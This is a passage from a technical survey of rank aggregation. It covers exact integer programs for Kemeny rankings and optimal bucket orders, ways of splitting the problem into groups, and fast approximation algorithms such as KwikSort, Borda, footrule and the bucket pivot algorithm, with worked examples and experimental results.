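The second condition makes the ranking transitive, so if a is at least level with b, and b with c, then a is at least level with c. Changing ≥ back to = gives the program for strict rankings.

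To find the median ranking with ties, the solver multiplies each entry of the combined input matrix by its variable and maximizes the sum of the products. For the ten voters in the earlier example, whose entries are 4 for (a, b) and 2 for (b, a), a tie adds 6 to this sum, a above b adds 4, and b above a adds 2. Yoo and Escobedo (2020), in *A new binary programming formulation and social choice property*, proposed a program of this form that has fewer variables and conditions than an earlier one and is faster to solve. In *Beyond Kemeny rank aggregation*, Akbari and Escobedo give an exact program for any tie penalty p.

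The optimal bucket order had no exact program until Aledo and colleagues published one in their paper on weak order outputs. They write the bucket order's matrix entry as

B(a, b) = (x(a, b) − x(b, a) + 1) / 2,

which is 1, 1/2 or 0 as required. An absolute value is not linear, so they add one variable per pair and require it to be at least B − C and at least C − B.

When the shares in C come from complete ballots, the relaxation, which drops the whole-number requirement, gives no useful lower bound on its own. The solver can set every x(a, b) equal to the share C(a, b), which meets all the conditions, makes B equal to C and gives D = 0. It then has to build a useful bound by branching and adding conditions of its own.

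Assigning a penalty directly to each of the three possible outcomes for a pair avoids this. The expression x(a, b) + x(b, a) − 1 is 1 for a tie and 0 otherwise, while 1 − x(b, a) is 1 only if a is strictly above b. Multiplying each expression by the penalty for its outcome gives a linear objective without extra variables. For profile P, where three voters submit a, b, c and two submit b, c, a, the relaxation then gives D = 1.0, which is the true optimum. Aledo and colleagues did not test this version, so it is unclear how much time it would save on large problems.

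### Optimal bucket orders for up to 250 items

Aledo and colleagues ran their program on 50 matrices with 50 to 250 items, drawn from PrefLib and from the MovieLens film ratings. An earlier study had run each of nine evolutionary algorithms 30 times on every matrix. The best bucket orders from that study were optimal for 47 of the matrices. For the other three, which had 142, 163 and 240 items, the program found better bucket orders, but each improvement was less than 0.1 percent.

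They tested two ways of handling the transitivity conditions, of which there are 15.4 million for 250 items. One gives the solver all the conditions at the start. The other starts with the conditions for triples in which a cycle is plausible, meaning that all three shares around the cycle are at least 1/4, and adds other conditions only when a candidate solution violates them. Every matrix with up to 100 items took less than 17 minutes to solve, even with all the conditions included. The table shows the five largest matrices.

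| Items | Voters | Lowest D | Average error per entry | Time, all conditions at the start | Time, conditions added as needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 936 | 8,421.7 | 0.21 | 1.1 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 240 | 5 | 5,556.2 | 0.10 | 11.1 hours | 3 minutes |
| 242 | 5 | 10,913.4 | 0.19 | 21.5 hours | 33 minutes |
| 250 | 942 | 12,281.8 | 0.20 | 29.0 hours | 14.0 hours |
| 250 | 939 | 12,257.5 | 0.20 | 33.8 hours | 3.4 hours |

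Adding conditions as needed usually helps on large problems, but not always. The matrix with 240 items is much closer to a bucket order than the others, and it was by far the quickest to solve. Another matrix was still unsolved after two days.

The same program can show whether an optimum is unique. After finding one solution, Aledo and colleagues solve the program again, requiring at least one variable to differ from that solution. Of 30 smaller PrefLib matrices, with 5 to 55 items, 23 had a single optimal bucket order. Each matrix took less than five seconds.

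### Prescribing the shape of the result

An integer program also makes it easy to impose requirements on the result. To fix the number of buckets, Aledo and colleagues add a 0/1 variable for each item-bucket pair, recording whether the item is in that bucket, and require every bucket to hold at least one item. Requiring each bucket to hold an exact number of items instead fixes the bucket sizes.

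For a ranked top k, a 0/1 variable marks the n − k items that share the last bucket. The other k items can form any bucket order above it. A fairness requirement limits each group's share of the items in the first bucket, the first two buckets together, and so on, up to rounding. A separate limit for each bucket would have little effect, because rounding would let either group fill a one-item bucket.

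The optimal bucket order for the paper's eight-item running example is 1 3 | 2 4 7 | 8 | 5 6. The table gives the lowest D under various requirements.

| Requirement | Lowest D |
|---|---|
| none | 10.78 |
| five buckets | 11.34 |
| four buckets of two | 11.46 |
| half of the items from {1, 3, 4, 8} and half from {2, 5, 6, 7}, at every level | 11.86 |
| two buckets | 12.14 |
| a ranked top four, the rest tied | 12.66 |
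| two buckets of four | 13.14 |

The best result with a ranked top four is 1 3 | 4 7 | 2 5 6 8. Cutting off the unrestricted optimum after four items would not give this result, because its second bucket, {2, 4, 7}, covers both fourth and fifth place. The objective still penalizes ties in the last bucket, so it favors leaving out items on which the voters are evenly split. If the order of the rejected items doesn't matter, it might be better to drop pairs of rejected items from D.

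These requirements can increase D substantially. In one PrefLib matrix with 16 items, the best bucket order has 13 buckets and D = 1.45. With only two buckets, D rises to 52.64. Dividing the items into three arbitrary groups and requiring proportional shares gives D = 42.32.

Adding buckets until D stops falling is also not a reliable way to find the best number of buckets. Aledo and colleagues give a four-item matrix for which the lowest D is 2.6 with either two or four buckets, but at least 2.8 with three.

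Fixing the number of buckets took at most 51 seconds on the 30 smaller matrices, but the hardest fairness problem took 21 hours.

### Splitting the items into groups

We can often divide the problem before running a solver. By the extended Condorcet criterion, if every item in one group beats every item in another, every Kemeny ranking puts the first group ahead of the second. We can then rank each group separately and join the results.

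Yoo and Escobedo require a decisive majority, meaning more than half of all voters, because a plain majority is not enough when ballots and results may contain ties.

Akbari and Escobedo (2023), in *Approximate Condorcet Partitioning*, illustrate this with six ballots, written here with letters:

- a | c | b d | e | f, from two voters
- a | e | b d | c | f
- a | b | d | c e | f
- a | b c | d | f | e
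- a b | c | e | f | d

Their algorithm counts how many other items each item beats decisively. The counts for a to f are 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Sorting by these counts gives the provisional groups {a}, {b, c}, {d}, {e} and {f}. Each item must decisively beat every item in the later groups, but only three of the six voters put b above d, so the algorithm merges {b, c} with {d}. The result is a, then b, c and d in some order, then e, then f.

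Only b, c and d remain to be ranked, and they have 13 possible bucket orders, compared with 4,683 for all six items. Two of the 13, b | c | d and b c | d, tie for the lowest total distance, so there are two medians. The algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to n², and Akbari and Escobedo prove that it always finds the split with the most groups.

In *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties*, Kawashima and Sukegawa (2026) draw an arrow from x to y if putting x above y is the best choice for that pair on its own. They draw arrows in both directions if a tie is best or if exactly two of the three choices are equally good, and no arrow if all three are equally good. Two items belong to the same group if each can be reached from the other along arrows. Kawashima and Sukegawa prove that an arrow between two groups fixes the order of its two items in every optimal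 ranking.

Suppose that the ballots are strict, a majority prefers b to c, and the voters are evenly split between d and each of the other two. The older criterion puts all three in one group. Under the newer criterion, d has no arrows, because an evenly split pair adds the same amount to the total distance whether it is ordered either way or tied. The newer criterion also shows that b must come above c in every median.

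By a second theorem, if a tie is at least as good as either order for every pair in a group, some optimal ranking ties the whole group.

Kawashima and Sukegawa allow any penalties for the three choices, so their theorems also apply to the optimal bucket order, although they don't discuss this application. For this problem, a single arrow means a share above 3/4. If all the shares between two groups are above 3/4 in the same direction, we can solve the groups separately. Any such group can become one bucket if its internal shares are all between 1/4 and 3/4. Kawashima and Sukegawa leave the design of algorithms to future work.

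An older method for strict ballots, by Nadja Betzler, Robert Bredereck and Rolf Niedermeier, looks for an item e such that, for every other item, at least three quarters of the voters agree on whether it belongs above or below e. The items above e and those below it can then be ranked separately. If three quarters of the voters put x above e and three quarters put e above y, at least half must put x above y. The three researchers proved that splitting by majorities always divides the items at least as finely as this method does.

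Splitting can save a lot of time. Betzler and colleagues measured speedups of up to 35 times, and Yoo and Escobedo saved between 25 and 96 percent of the time on the PrefLib instances that could be split. But large problems rarely split well. Of the 113 instances with more than 100 items that Akbari and Escobedo examined, 109 either could not be split or had more than 95 percent of their items in one group.

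### Settling pairs one at a time

Even when no group separates, we can sometimes prove the order of individual pairs. Suppose some Kemeny ranking puts y above x, with a set Z of items between them. We could move y to just below x, or move x to just above y. Either move gains the margin of x over y, but the first loses the margins of y over the items in Z, and the second loses the margins of those items over x. If at least one of these moves lowers the score for every possible Z, then x comes above y in every Kemeny ranking.

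Robin Milosz and Sylvie Hamel (2020) gave the two moves equal weight. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, chose the weights that give the strongest result for each pair.

Condorcet's example with 60 voters shows the difference. The voters prefer a to b by a margin of 6, b to c by 24 and c to a by 10. These preferences form a cycle, so no split is possible. In the test of b against c, only a could stand between them. The two moves would lose margins of 10 and 6, and their average of 8 is less than 24, so b comes above c in every Kemeny ranking. In the test of c against a, the two moves would lose 6 and 24. Their average of 15 is more than 10, so the test is inconclusive with equal weights. Putting all the weight on the move that loses 6 proves that c comes above a, because 6 is less than 10. The only Kemeny ranking is therefore b,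 c, a, and no search is needed.

Each settled pair fixes a variable in the integer program and makes it easier to settle others. It can also allow a split that the majorities alone would not. For 500 items and ten voters drawn from a Mallows model with θ = 0.9, the largest group averaged 484 items after the ordinary split and 100 after Phung and Hamel's full procedure.

### What makes a problem hard in practice

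The largest strict problem that Emond and Mason solved exactly in 2002 had 15 items. Conitzer, Davenport and Kalagnanam reached 40 items in 2006, and Betzler and colleagues reached 200 in 2014. For rankings with ties, Yoo and Escobedo reached 210. These were the best cases. In their paper on tie penalties, Akbari and Escobedo describe exact methods as reliable mostly for tens of items.

Phung and Hamel have since solved nearly all of the 2,400 Mallows profiles they generated with strict ballots, 100 items and 5 to 20 voters, using at most 300 seconds of solving time per profile on a laptop. The four profiles that exceeded this limit all had five voters and θ = 0.98, so a voter orders two neighboring items correctly only 50.5 percent of the time. Only four of PrefLib's complete strict profiles exceeded the limit, and each had a group of more than 200 items that the ordinary split could not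 divide.

The number of items is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. With 500 items and θ = 0.75, the largest group left after all the reductions contained about 11 items on average, which is trivial to solve. At θ = 0.95 the reductions still settled about 95 percent of the pairs, but the largest group contained 496 of the 500 items. The unsettled pairs numbered more than 6,000 and were spread widely enough to keep nearly all the items in one group.

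If the ballots are noisy estimates of one true order, the exact Kemeny ranking matters least for the profiles that are hardest to solve, because their ballots are nearly random and give little information about that order. In an election, however, the exact ranking matters even when the vote is close, because it decides who wins.

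## Fast algorithms that return a strict ranking

Exact methods can be too slow for profiles with several hundred items and little agreement, or for a search site, which may need its ranking in a fraction of a second. Faster algorithms don't prove that their ranking is optimal, though some have a proved approximation ratio.

Condorcet's example with 60 voters is small enough to run these algorithms by hand. 23 voters submit a, b, c; 17 submit b, c, a; 10 submit c, a, b; 8 submit c, b, a; and 2 submit b, a, c. Majorities put a above b by 33 to 27, b above c by 42 to 18 and c above a by 35 to 25. The only Kemeny ranking is b, c, a, with a score of 76.

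### Returning one of the votes

The simplest method computes the Kemeny score of every ballot and returns the ballot with the lowest score. Its approximation ratio is 2, which van Zuylen and Williamson (2008) call a folklore result in *Deterministic Algorithms for Rank Aggregation and Other Ranking and Clustering Problems*. To prove it, let K be a Kemeny ranking and v the ballot closest to K. By the triangle inequality, the distance from v to any ballot w is at most the distance from v to K plus the distance from K to w. Since v is the closest ballot to K, this sum is at most twice the distance from K to w. Summing over all ballots w shows that v's score is at most twice K's, and the returned ballot scores no higher than v.

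A ballot drawn at random is also at most twice as bad as K on average. Suppose a share s of the voters put a above b. A random ballot agrees with them with probability s, contradicting a share 1 − s of the voters, and puts b above a with probability 1 − s, contradicting a share s. The expected share of contradicted voters is therefore 2s(1 − s), which is at most twice the smaller of s and 1 − s.

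The ratio can come close to 2. Suppose 100 voters rank 200 items in the same order, except that each voter swaps a different pair of adjacent items. The common order scores 100, while every ballot scores 2 × 99 = 198. Returning a single ballot keeps that voter's swap, even though the other 99 voters rank the pair the other way.

### The best ranking by Spearman's footrule

Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved that the footrule distance, the total number of places that the items move, is at least the Kendall tau distance and at most twice that distance.

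The upper limit holds because a swap of two neighbors moves two items by one place each, which changes the footrule distance by at most two. For the lower limit, take a pair with x above y in the first ranking and y above x in the second. If x moves down at least as far as y's old place, we assign the pair to x. Otherwise y moves up past x's new place, and we assign the pair to y. An item that moves d places receives at most one pair for each place it reaches or passes, so at most d pairs. The number of oppositely ordered pairs is therefore at most the footrule distance.

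Let f be a ranking with the smallest total footrule distance to the ballots. Its Kemeny score is at most its footrule total, which is at most the footrule total of a Kemeny ranking, which is at most twice the minimum Kemeny score. The approximation ratio is therefore at most 2.

Unlike the Kemeny ranking, f is easy to compute. Dwork and colleagues observe that putting an item in a given place adds the same amount to the total distance wherever the other items go. That amount is the sum, over all voters, of the difference between that place and the voter's place for the item. In Condorcet's example the amounts are as follows.

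| Item | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 62 | 48 | 58 |
| b | 51 | 29 | 69 |
| c | 67 | 43 | 53 |

Every item has its smallest footrule distance in second place, but only one can go there. The algorithm therefore assigns the n items to n places so that the total distance is as small as possible. This is a matching problem, which standard methods solve in time proportional to n^2.5. Here the result is a, b, c, with a footrule total of 144 and a Kemeny score of 80.

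If the items' median places are all different, ordering the items by median place minimizes the footrule total, so no matching is necessary. In profile P, where three voters submit a, b, c and two submit b, c, a, the median places of a, b and c are 1, 2 and 3.

The method is harder to apply to search engine results because the engines return different sets of pages, and minimizing the total footrule distance over such partial lists is NP-hard. Dwork and colleagues instead divide each page's position in a list by the length of that list, so that 10th of 20 counts the same as 50th of 100, and solve the matching problem with these scaled positions.

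### Borda and Copeland as approximations

Borda's rule, which sorts the items by pairwise votes, and Copeland's rule, which sorts them by pairwise wins, are also fast approximations to Kemeny's. Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra proved that Borda's approximation ratio is 5. Copeland's is 4. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) gives proofs for versions of both rules that also accept prescribed orders for some pairs.

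Borda's rule sorts items by I(x), the average number of items above x on a ballot. The average distance from its ranking to a voter is at most 5K, where K is the average distance from a Kemeny ranking to a voter. To prove this, take each pair containing x and find the share of voters who contradict the Kemeny ranking on it. The number of items above x in the Kemeny ranking differs from I(x) by at most the sum of these shares. Each pair contains two items, so the differences for all items add up to at most 2K. Sorting by I(x) minimizes this total, so Borda's differences also add up to at most 2K. The Borda and Kemeny rankings are therefore at a footrule distance of at most 4K, and they order at most 4K pairs oppositely. Each such pair adds at most 1 to the average distance, so Borda's average distance is at most K + 4K = 5K.

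Copeland's rule sorts by J(x), the number of items that x fails to beat. For each voter, J(x) differs from the number of items above x on the ballot by at most the number of pairs containing x on which the voter opposes the majority. If no pair ties, the sum of these differences over all items and voters is at most twice the sum of the smaller counts. Sorting by J(x) can at most double this total, so the Kemeny score of Copeland's ranking is at most four times the sum of the smaller counts. That sum is at most the minimum Kemeny score, so Copeland's ranking scores at most four times the minimum. Phung and Hamel's proof also covers ties.

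The argument for Copeland only works if the shares come from real ballots. If they come from another source, such as match results, Copeland's proved ratio rises to 9, while Borda's stays at 5.

### KwikSort

In 2005, Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman adapted the sorting algorithm Quicksort to majority votes. Their algorithm, *KwikSort*, picks an item at random as the *pivot*. It puts every item that a majority prefers to the pivot above the pivot and the others below. It then repeats this within each group until no group has more than one item.

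In profile Q, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. If KwikSort picks a as the pivot, it puts c above a and b below, which gives c, a, b. Pivot b gives a, b, c, and pivot c gives b, c, a. These are the three Kemeny rankings of Q, so KwikSort always finds an optimal ranking there. Condorcet's 60 voters have the same cycle but unequal margins, so the same three rankings score 94, 80 and 76, an average of 83.3.

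KwikSort overrules a majority only when that majority is part of a cycle. Suppose a majority prefers x to y, but the algorithm puts y above x. Some pivot z must have separated them, with y above z and z above x, so majorities prefer y to z and z to x. The three majorities form a cycle, often called a *bad triangle*. All three items were in the same group when z became the pivot, and each was equally likely to be chosen, so each of the three majorities was equally likely to be overruled.

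This makes it possible to compare the algorithm with an optimal ranking one triangle at a time. When KwikSort follows the majority on a pair, it contradicts only the smaller share of voters, which is the best any ranking can do on that pair. When it breaks a triangle, it contradicts one of the three larger shares, on average a third of their sum. An optimal ranking contradicts at least the smaller share on the same pair, on average at least a third of the sum of the smaller shares. The larger shares in a cycle of three add up to at most 2, as shown earlier, so the smaller ones add up to at least 1. KwikSort's expected score is therefore at most twice the minimum.

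In a tournament of three single matches, the larger shares are all 1 and add up to 3. Any ranking must reverse at least one of the results, so the ratio is 3.

### KwikSort or the best vote

KwikSort's ratio of 2 is no better than that of returning a ballot, but the two methods do badly on different pairs. On pairs where the voters nearly agree, a random ballot produces, on average, almost twice the minimum number of disagreements with the voters, while KwikSort follows the majority unless the pair belongs to a broken triangle. Returning the better of KwikSort's ranking and the best ballot has a ratio of 11/7, or about 1.57.

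The factor 11/7 comes from averaging the two expected scores, with weight 3/7 on KwikSort and 4/7 on a random ballot. The better of the two scores cannot exceed this average. On a pair that KwikSort orders by majority, where a share t of voters prefer the opposite order, the average is at most 3/7 × t + 4/7 × 2t = 11/7 × t. In the worst triangle, the larger shares are 1/2, 3/4 and 3/4. Their sum, which determines KwikSort's cost, is 2. A random ballot's sum is 1/2 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 5/4. An optimal ranking can reverse the evenly split pair, for a sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The weighted average is 3/7 × 2 + 4/7 × 5/4 = 11/7, which is again 11/7 times the optimal sum.

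With three voters, every majority in a cycle has a share of exactly 2/3, so the worst triangle cannot occur. Weights of 2/5 and 3/5 then give a ratio of 6/5, so a ranking within 20 percent of the minimum is easy to find.

These guarantees hold on average over the random pivots, and a single run can do worse. Van Zuylen and Williamson choose the pivots without randomness. For each possible pivot, their algorithm lists the pairs whose majority preference would be overruled and divides the sum of the larger shares by the sum of the smaller shares. It then chooses the pivot with the lowest quotient. By the same triangle argument, the larger shares summed over all pivots total at most twice the smaller ones, so some pivot has a quotient of at most 2.

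In Condorcet's example, choosing a as the pivot would overrule a majority of 42 to 18, a quotient of 2.33. The quotient is 35/25 = 1.4 for b and 33/27 = 1.22 for c. The algorithm chooses c, which has the smallest quotient, and returns the Kemeny ranking. Its running time is proportional to n³, compared with n² for random pivots. Taking the better of its ranking and the best ballot gives an approximation ratio of 8/5.

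Van Zuylen and Williamson also show how to repair a ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. Suppose every voter puts x above y, but the ranking has y above x. We could move y to just below x, or x to just above y. If neither move would violate another unanimous preference, at least one of them lowers the score. Repeating this step removes all such contradictions, so respecting unanimity never makes an approximation worse.

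### Rounding a linear program

Ailon, Charikar and Newman also present a more accurate algorithm. It first solves the linear relaxation of the integer program, which gives each variable x(a, b) a value from 0 to 1. It then sorts with random pivots, as KwikSort does, but places item i above pivot k with probability x(i, k) instead of following the majority.

If i or k is the pivot, the pair's expected cost equals its cost in the relaxation. A pair can cost more only if a third item is the pivot when the two are separated, and comparing costs over triples shows that the expected total is at most twice the minimum. Taking the better of this ranking and the best ballot reduces the ratio to 4/3. Van Zuylen and Williamson found a deterministic version with the same ratio.

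The proof compares the result with the minimum of the relaxation. For strict ballots, that minimum is therefore always at least three quarters of the Kemeny score, a bound that also helps exact solvers. The disadvantage is that the number of constraints in the linear program grows as n³. Van Zuylen and Williamson expected standard software to solve it slowly even for moderate n.

### Ballots with ties

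An algorithm that must return a strict ranking cannot return a ballot that contains ties. Ailon's *RepeatChoice* starts with all the items tied and goes through the ballots in random order, using each one to break whatever ties remain. If a share s of the voters put x above y and a share t put y above x, the first ballot that orders the pair decides it. The expected share of voters whose preference on the pair is reversed is 2st/(s + t), which is at most twice the smaller of s and t, so the approximation ratio is again 2.

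Van Zuylen and Williamson get a ratio of 8/5 without a linear program by combining RepeatChoice with their choice of pivots. Ailon's best ratio, 3/2, requires a linear program. Before using the values of x as probabilities, his algorithm moves most of them toward 0 or 1, for example from 2/3 to 3/4 and from 1/3 to 1/4.

These ratios count only the pairs that the result and a ballot put in opposite orders. Including the penalty for pairs tied on a ballot would only bring the ratios closer to 1, because that penalty is the same for every strict ranking.

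### As close as one likes, in theory

Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2007), in *How to Rank with Few Errors*, gave a *polynomial-time approximation scheme* for Kemeny consensus. For any chosen error ε > 0, it returns a ranking with an expected score of at most 1 + ε times the minimum, in time polynomial in n. Feedback arc set on general graphs has no such scheme unless P = NP, because approximating it within a ratio of about 1.36 is NP-hard.

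The algorithm starts from a ranking whose score is within a constant factor of the best possible, such as Borda's, and moves single items to better places until no such move helps. It then cuts the ranking in two at a random point in the middle third, and keeps cutting the parts. For each part it also runs an older algorithm, whose error is at most β times the square of the number of items, and keeps whichever order scores lower.

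If the voters disagree a lot, the minimum score is proportional to n², so an error of βn² is relatively small. If they largely agree, the ranking after the single moves is already close to an optimal one, and a random cut puts few items on the wrong side. Moving a misplaced item from its position in one ranking to its position in the other improves neither ranking, so the votes between it and the items it would pass must be close to balanced, and misplacing it adds little to the score.

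The scheme is too slow to use. Its running time includes a term exponential in 1/β², and β is less than 10⁻¹¹¹ when ε = 0.1. Van Zuylen and Williamson describe the scheme as "of theoretical interest only".

### Local Kemenization

Dwork and colleagues proposed *local Kemenization*, a procedure for improving the ranking produced by any other method. It goes through that ranking from top to bottom and adds each item to the end of a new list, then moves the item up as long as a majority prefers it to the item directly above. The resulting ranking is *locally Kemeny optimal*, meaning that no swap of two neighbors lowers its score.

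Borda's ranking of P is b, a, c. The procedure first places b, then adds a below it. Three of the five voters prefer a to b, so a moves above b. The procedure then adds c at the bottom, where it stays because every voter prefers b to c. The result, a, b, c, is the Kemeny ranking.

The new list reverses a pair only if a majority disagrees with the initial order of that pair, so the score never rises and any approximation ratio of the initial ranking still holds. The new list also meets the extended Condorcet criterion. Dwork and colleagues regard this as a defense against spam, meaning pages that rank too high because someone manipulated a search engine. If fewer than half the engines rank a spam page too high, a majority still ranks the good pages above it, and so does the new list. The procedure can also process the first 100 items of the initial ranking without the rest.

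Swapping neighbors is a weak form of search. In Condorcet's example, the ranking c, a, b is locally Kemeny optimal because majorities prefer c to a and a to b, but its score is 94. Moving b from the bottom to the top gives the Kemeny ranking, which has a score of 76. A stronger *local search* tries moving each item to every position and repeats until no move helps.

### Markov chains

Dwork and colleagues also designed four methods based on Markov chains, which are random walks whose next step depends only on the current position. The walk moves from item to item, tending toward better ones, and the items are ranked by the share of time it spends at each in the long run. None of the four methods has a proved approximation ratio. They suit partial lists because the walk can connect two items even when no list ranks both.

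The four chains differ in how they choose the next item:

- MC1 picks at random among all the places at or above the current item on any list.
- MC2 picks a random list, then a random item at or above the current one on that list. Dwork and colleagues consider it the best at protecting minority and specialist views.
- MC3 picks a random list and a random item on it, and moves there if the list ranks that item higher. It generalizes Borda's rule.
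- MC4 picks a random item and moves there if a majority prefers it. It generalizes Copeland's rule.

Among Condorcet's 60 voters, MC3 spends about 40 percent of its time at b, 32 percent at a and 28 percent at c. MC4 does not use the size of the majorities and spends a third of its time at each. In P, an MC4 walk that reaches the Condorcet winner a never leaves. The other items can be ranked by placing a first, removing it and running the chain again on the rest.

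The following table gives each method's ratio for strict ballots and its result for Condorcet's 60 voters.

| Method | Proved ratio | Result | Kemeny score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best vote | 2 | b, c, a | 76 |
| Footrule | 2 | a, b, c | 80 |
| Borda | 5 | b, a, c | 86 |
| Copeland | 4 | three-way tie | 76 to 104, depending on the tie-break |
| KwikSort, random pivot | 2 | one of three rankings | 76, 80 or 94 |
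| KwikSort, chosen pivot | 2 | b, c, a | 76 |
| KwikSort or the best vote | 11/7 | b, c, a | 76 |
| Linear program or the best vote | 4/3 | b, c, a | 76 |
| Borda, then local Kemenization | 5 | a, b, c | 80 |
| MC3 | none | b, a, c | 86 |
| MC4 | none | three-way tie | 76 to 104, depending on the tie-break |

As of late 2026, the approximation scheme appears to be the only published method that guarantees a ratio below 4/3 regardless of the number of voters. Phung and Hamel's new ratios, from 4 to 9, are for the harder problem in which some pairs have a prescribed order.

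### What the tests found

Proved approximation ratios are a poor guide to typical performance. In *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, Ali and Meila (2011) ran 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms on 49 datasets. The datasets included results from four search engines for 37 queries, ski races with 59 competitors, and artificial ballots whose agreement ranged from strong to none.

Borda has the worst proved ratio in the table, 5, but it was never more than 2.5 percent above the minimum. It was also the fastest method that improved considerably on a random ballot. Copeland always did better than Borda but took longer, about ten times as long on the search results. The methods with the best ratios were not the best in practice. KwikSort with chosen pivots did reasonably well, but a simplified version of an exact search almost always did better in similar time. The footrule method was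 among the slowest.

Local search was the most accurate of the fast methods. On the search results, with about 315 pages per query, its rankings scored on average within 0.05 percent of the minimum, and it was at least a hundred times faster than integer programming. A single run found the optimum about half the time, so Ali and Meila recommend several runs from different starting rankings. If five runs were independent, all five would miss the optimum about once in 32 times.

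The percentages make every method look good when the voters disagree. With 100 random ballots, the majority on an average pair has about 54 votes, so a ranking chosen at random scores on average at most about 9 percent above the minimum. The search data have a similar weakness because about two thirds of each ballot was random. Each engine supplied only its top 100 results, and the experimenters added the other engines' pages below them in random order.

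Ali and Meila find Borda sufficient when voters agree strongly, and local search worth the extra time when they agree weakly. In their view, when voters don't agree at all, a single additional ballot can change the Kemeny ranking completely, so a precise answer has little meaning. Their findings on Borda, Copeland and local search agree with an earlier comparison by Schalekamp and van Zuylen (2009). According to Brancotte and colleagues, other comparisons have disagreed about which algorithms work best, partly because they used different data and measures.

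Phung and Hamel tested a newer kind of method that cuts the items into blocks of limited size, solves each block exactly and joins the results. They used 100 artificial profiles of 50 items for each number of voters, with blocks of up to 20 items. When the cuts relied only on pairwise majorities, the method found an optimal ranking for 66 of the 100 profiles with 20 voters, but only 19 of those with four. Proving the order of as many pairs as possible before cutting raised these numbers to 98 and 65. With five voters, it raised the number only from 19 to 21.

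For any particular profile, dividing a ranking's score by a lower bound on the Kemeny score gives an upper limit on its ratio to the optimum, even when the optimum is unknown. In Condorcet's example, the smaller counts from the three pairs add up to a lower bound of 27 + 18 + 25 = 70. The footrule ranking scores 80, so it is at most about 14 percent above the minimum, a much tighter limit than the method's general ratio of 2. The linear relaxation has a minimum of 76, which lowers the limit to about 5 percent.

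## Fast algorithms that return ties

A fast algorithm that can put several items in one bucket needs a rule for when to do so, and the right rule depends on the objective. The table compares the three rules for a single pair and applies them to the ten voters from the earlier example, where four put a above b, three put b above a, and three tie them.

| Objective | Tie the pair when | Ten voters |
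|---|---|---|
| Median ranking with ties (p = 1/2) | more voters tie it than the margin | tie, since 3 is more than 1 |
| The version with p = 1 | the voters who tie it outnumber each other group | a above b, since 4 is more than 3 |
| Optimal bucket order | the share is between 1/4 and 3/4 | tie, since the share is 0.55 |

On strict ballots, only the bucket order rule ever requires a tie, so a method designed for one objective can do badly on another.

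### The bucket pivot algorithm

Gionis and colleagues published the *bucket pivot algorithm* together with the optimal bucket order problem, and it became the problem's standard fast method. It works like KwikSort but with three groups instead of two. It picks a random item as the pivot and looks up every other item's share against it. Items with a share above 3/4 go above the pivot, items with a share below 1/4 go below it, and the rest join the pivot's bucket, which is then final. The algorithm repeats these steps separately within the groups above and below.

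In profile P, the shares are 0.6 for a over b, 0.6 for a over c and 1 for b over c. If b is the pivot, a joins its bucket and c goes below, which gives the optimal bucket order a b | c with D = 1.0. If a is the pivot, both other items join it, giving a single bucket with D = 1.4. The algorithm never compares b with c in this case, so it ties them even though all five voters put b above c. If c is the pivot, the algorithm returns b | a c, also with D = 1.4. The average D over the three pivots is about 1.27.

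*A randomized approximation algorithm for computing bucket orders* (Ukkonen et al., 2009) proves that the expected D is at most a constant times the minimum. The triangle argument for KwikSort also yields values for the constant. A pair that contains the pivot always gets its best treatment, so an avoidable error can occur only when a third item is the pivot and the best pairwise choices for the three items don't fit into one bucket order. Each of the three is equally likely to be the pivot, so we can add up the errors from the three pivots and divide by the smallest total error of any bucket order on the same three pairs.

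For complete ballots, the worst case has a and b evenly split, b and c evenly split, and a share of just over 3/4 for a over c. Choosing a as the pivot ties b with a and puts b above c, an error of 1/2 on that pair. Choosing c puts a above b, also an error of 1/2, and choosing b ties a with c, an error of 1/4. These errors add up to 5/4, while a single bucket has a total error of 1/4, so the ratio is 5.

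The ratio can be worse for tables that don't come from complete ballots. Suppose a beats c in every match, c beats b in every match, and a beats b in exactly three quarters of their matches. Pivot a ties b with a, which puts b above c even though b lost every match against c, an error of 1. Pivot b ties a with b, which puts c above a, also an error of 1. Pivot c puts a above b, an error of 1/4. These errors add up to 9/4, while the best order a, c, b has a total error of 1/4, so the ratio is 9.

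### Choosing the pivot with more care

These examples show that the algorithm has two weaknesses. It picks the pivot at random, and that pivot alone decides where every other item goes. *Utopia in the solution of the Bucket Order Problem* (Aledo, Gámez and Rosete, 2017) addresses both. Its "least indecision" rule picks the item whose shares are closest to 0, 1/2 and 1, the values a bucket order can produce. In P, two of a's shares are off by 0.1, compared with one each for b and c. The rule avoids a but ranks b, the best pivot, equally with c, which is no better than a.

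Their other change compares each new item with every item already in the pivot's bucket and averages the shares. Suppose a is the pivot in P and b has just joined it. The shares of a and b against c are 0.6 and 1, which average 0.8, so c goes below them and the result is the optimal a b | c. However, the order in which items arrive matters. If c joins a first, the average share against b is 0.3, and all three items end up in one bucket.

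On 50 PrefLib datasets, the two changes together made the results 17 percent more accurate than the original algorithm's and much less variable. The same researchers designed a 2021 algorithm for larger problems.

In 2018, Aledo and colleagues replaced the single pass with a search by *evolution strategies*. The search starts from one bucket order, such as the result of the bucket pivot algorithm or of Borda's rule with equal scores left tied. It makes several random variants and keeps the best one, or the original if none is better, then repeats. The changes include merging two neighboring buckets, splitting a bucket, moving an item to another bucket or a new bucket of its own, moving or swapping whole buckets, and reversing the order of several buckets.

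On 52 datasets with 50 to 250 items, the best strategy was 35 percent more accurate than the bucket pivot algorithm and 12.5 percent more accurate than the best method from 2017. Later exact solutions showed that nearly all the best bucket orders these searches found were optimal.

### Sorting first and cutting afterwards

Another approach is to put the items in a strict order and then decide where to place the bars between buckets. The method in *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* sorts the items by their median place on the ballots. Items in a bucket share the average of the places they cover, so a bucket that covers places s to e puts all its items at (s + e)/2. Let cost(s, e) be the sum of the differences between that value and the median places of the items in the bucket. The lowest cost of dividing the first e items into buckets is then

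best(e) = minimum over s ≤ e of [best(s − 1) + cost(s, e)],

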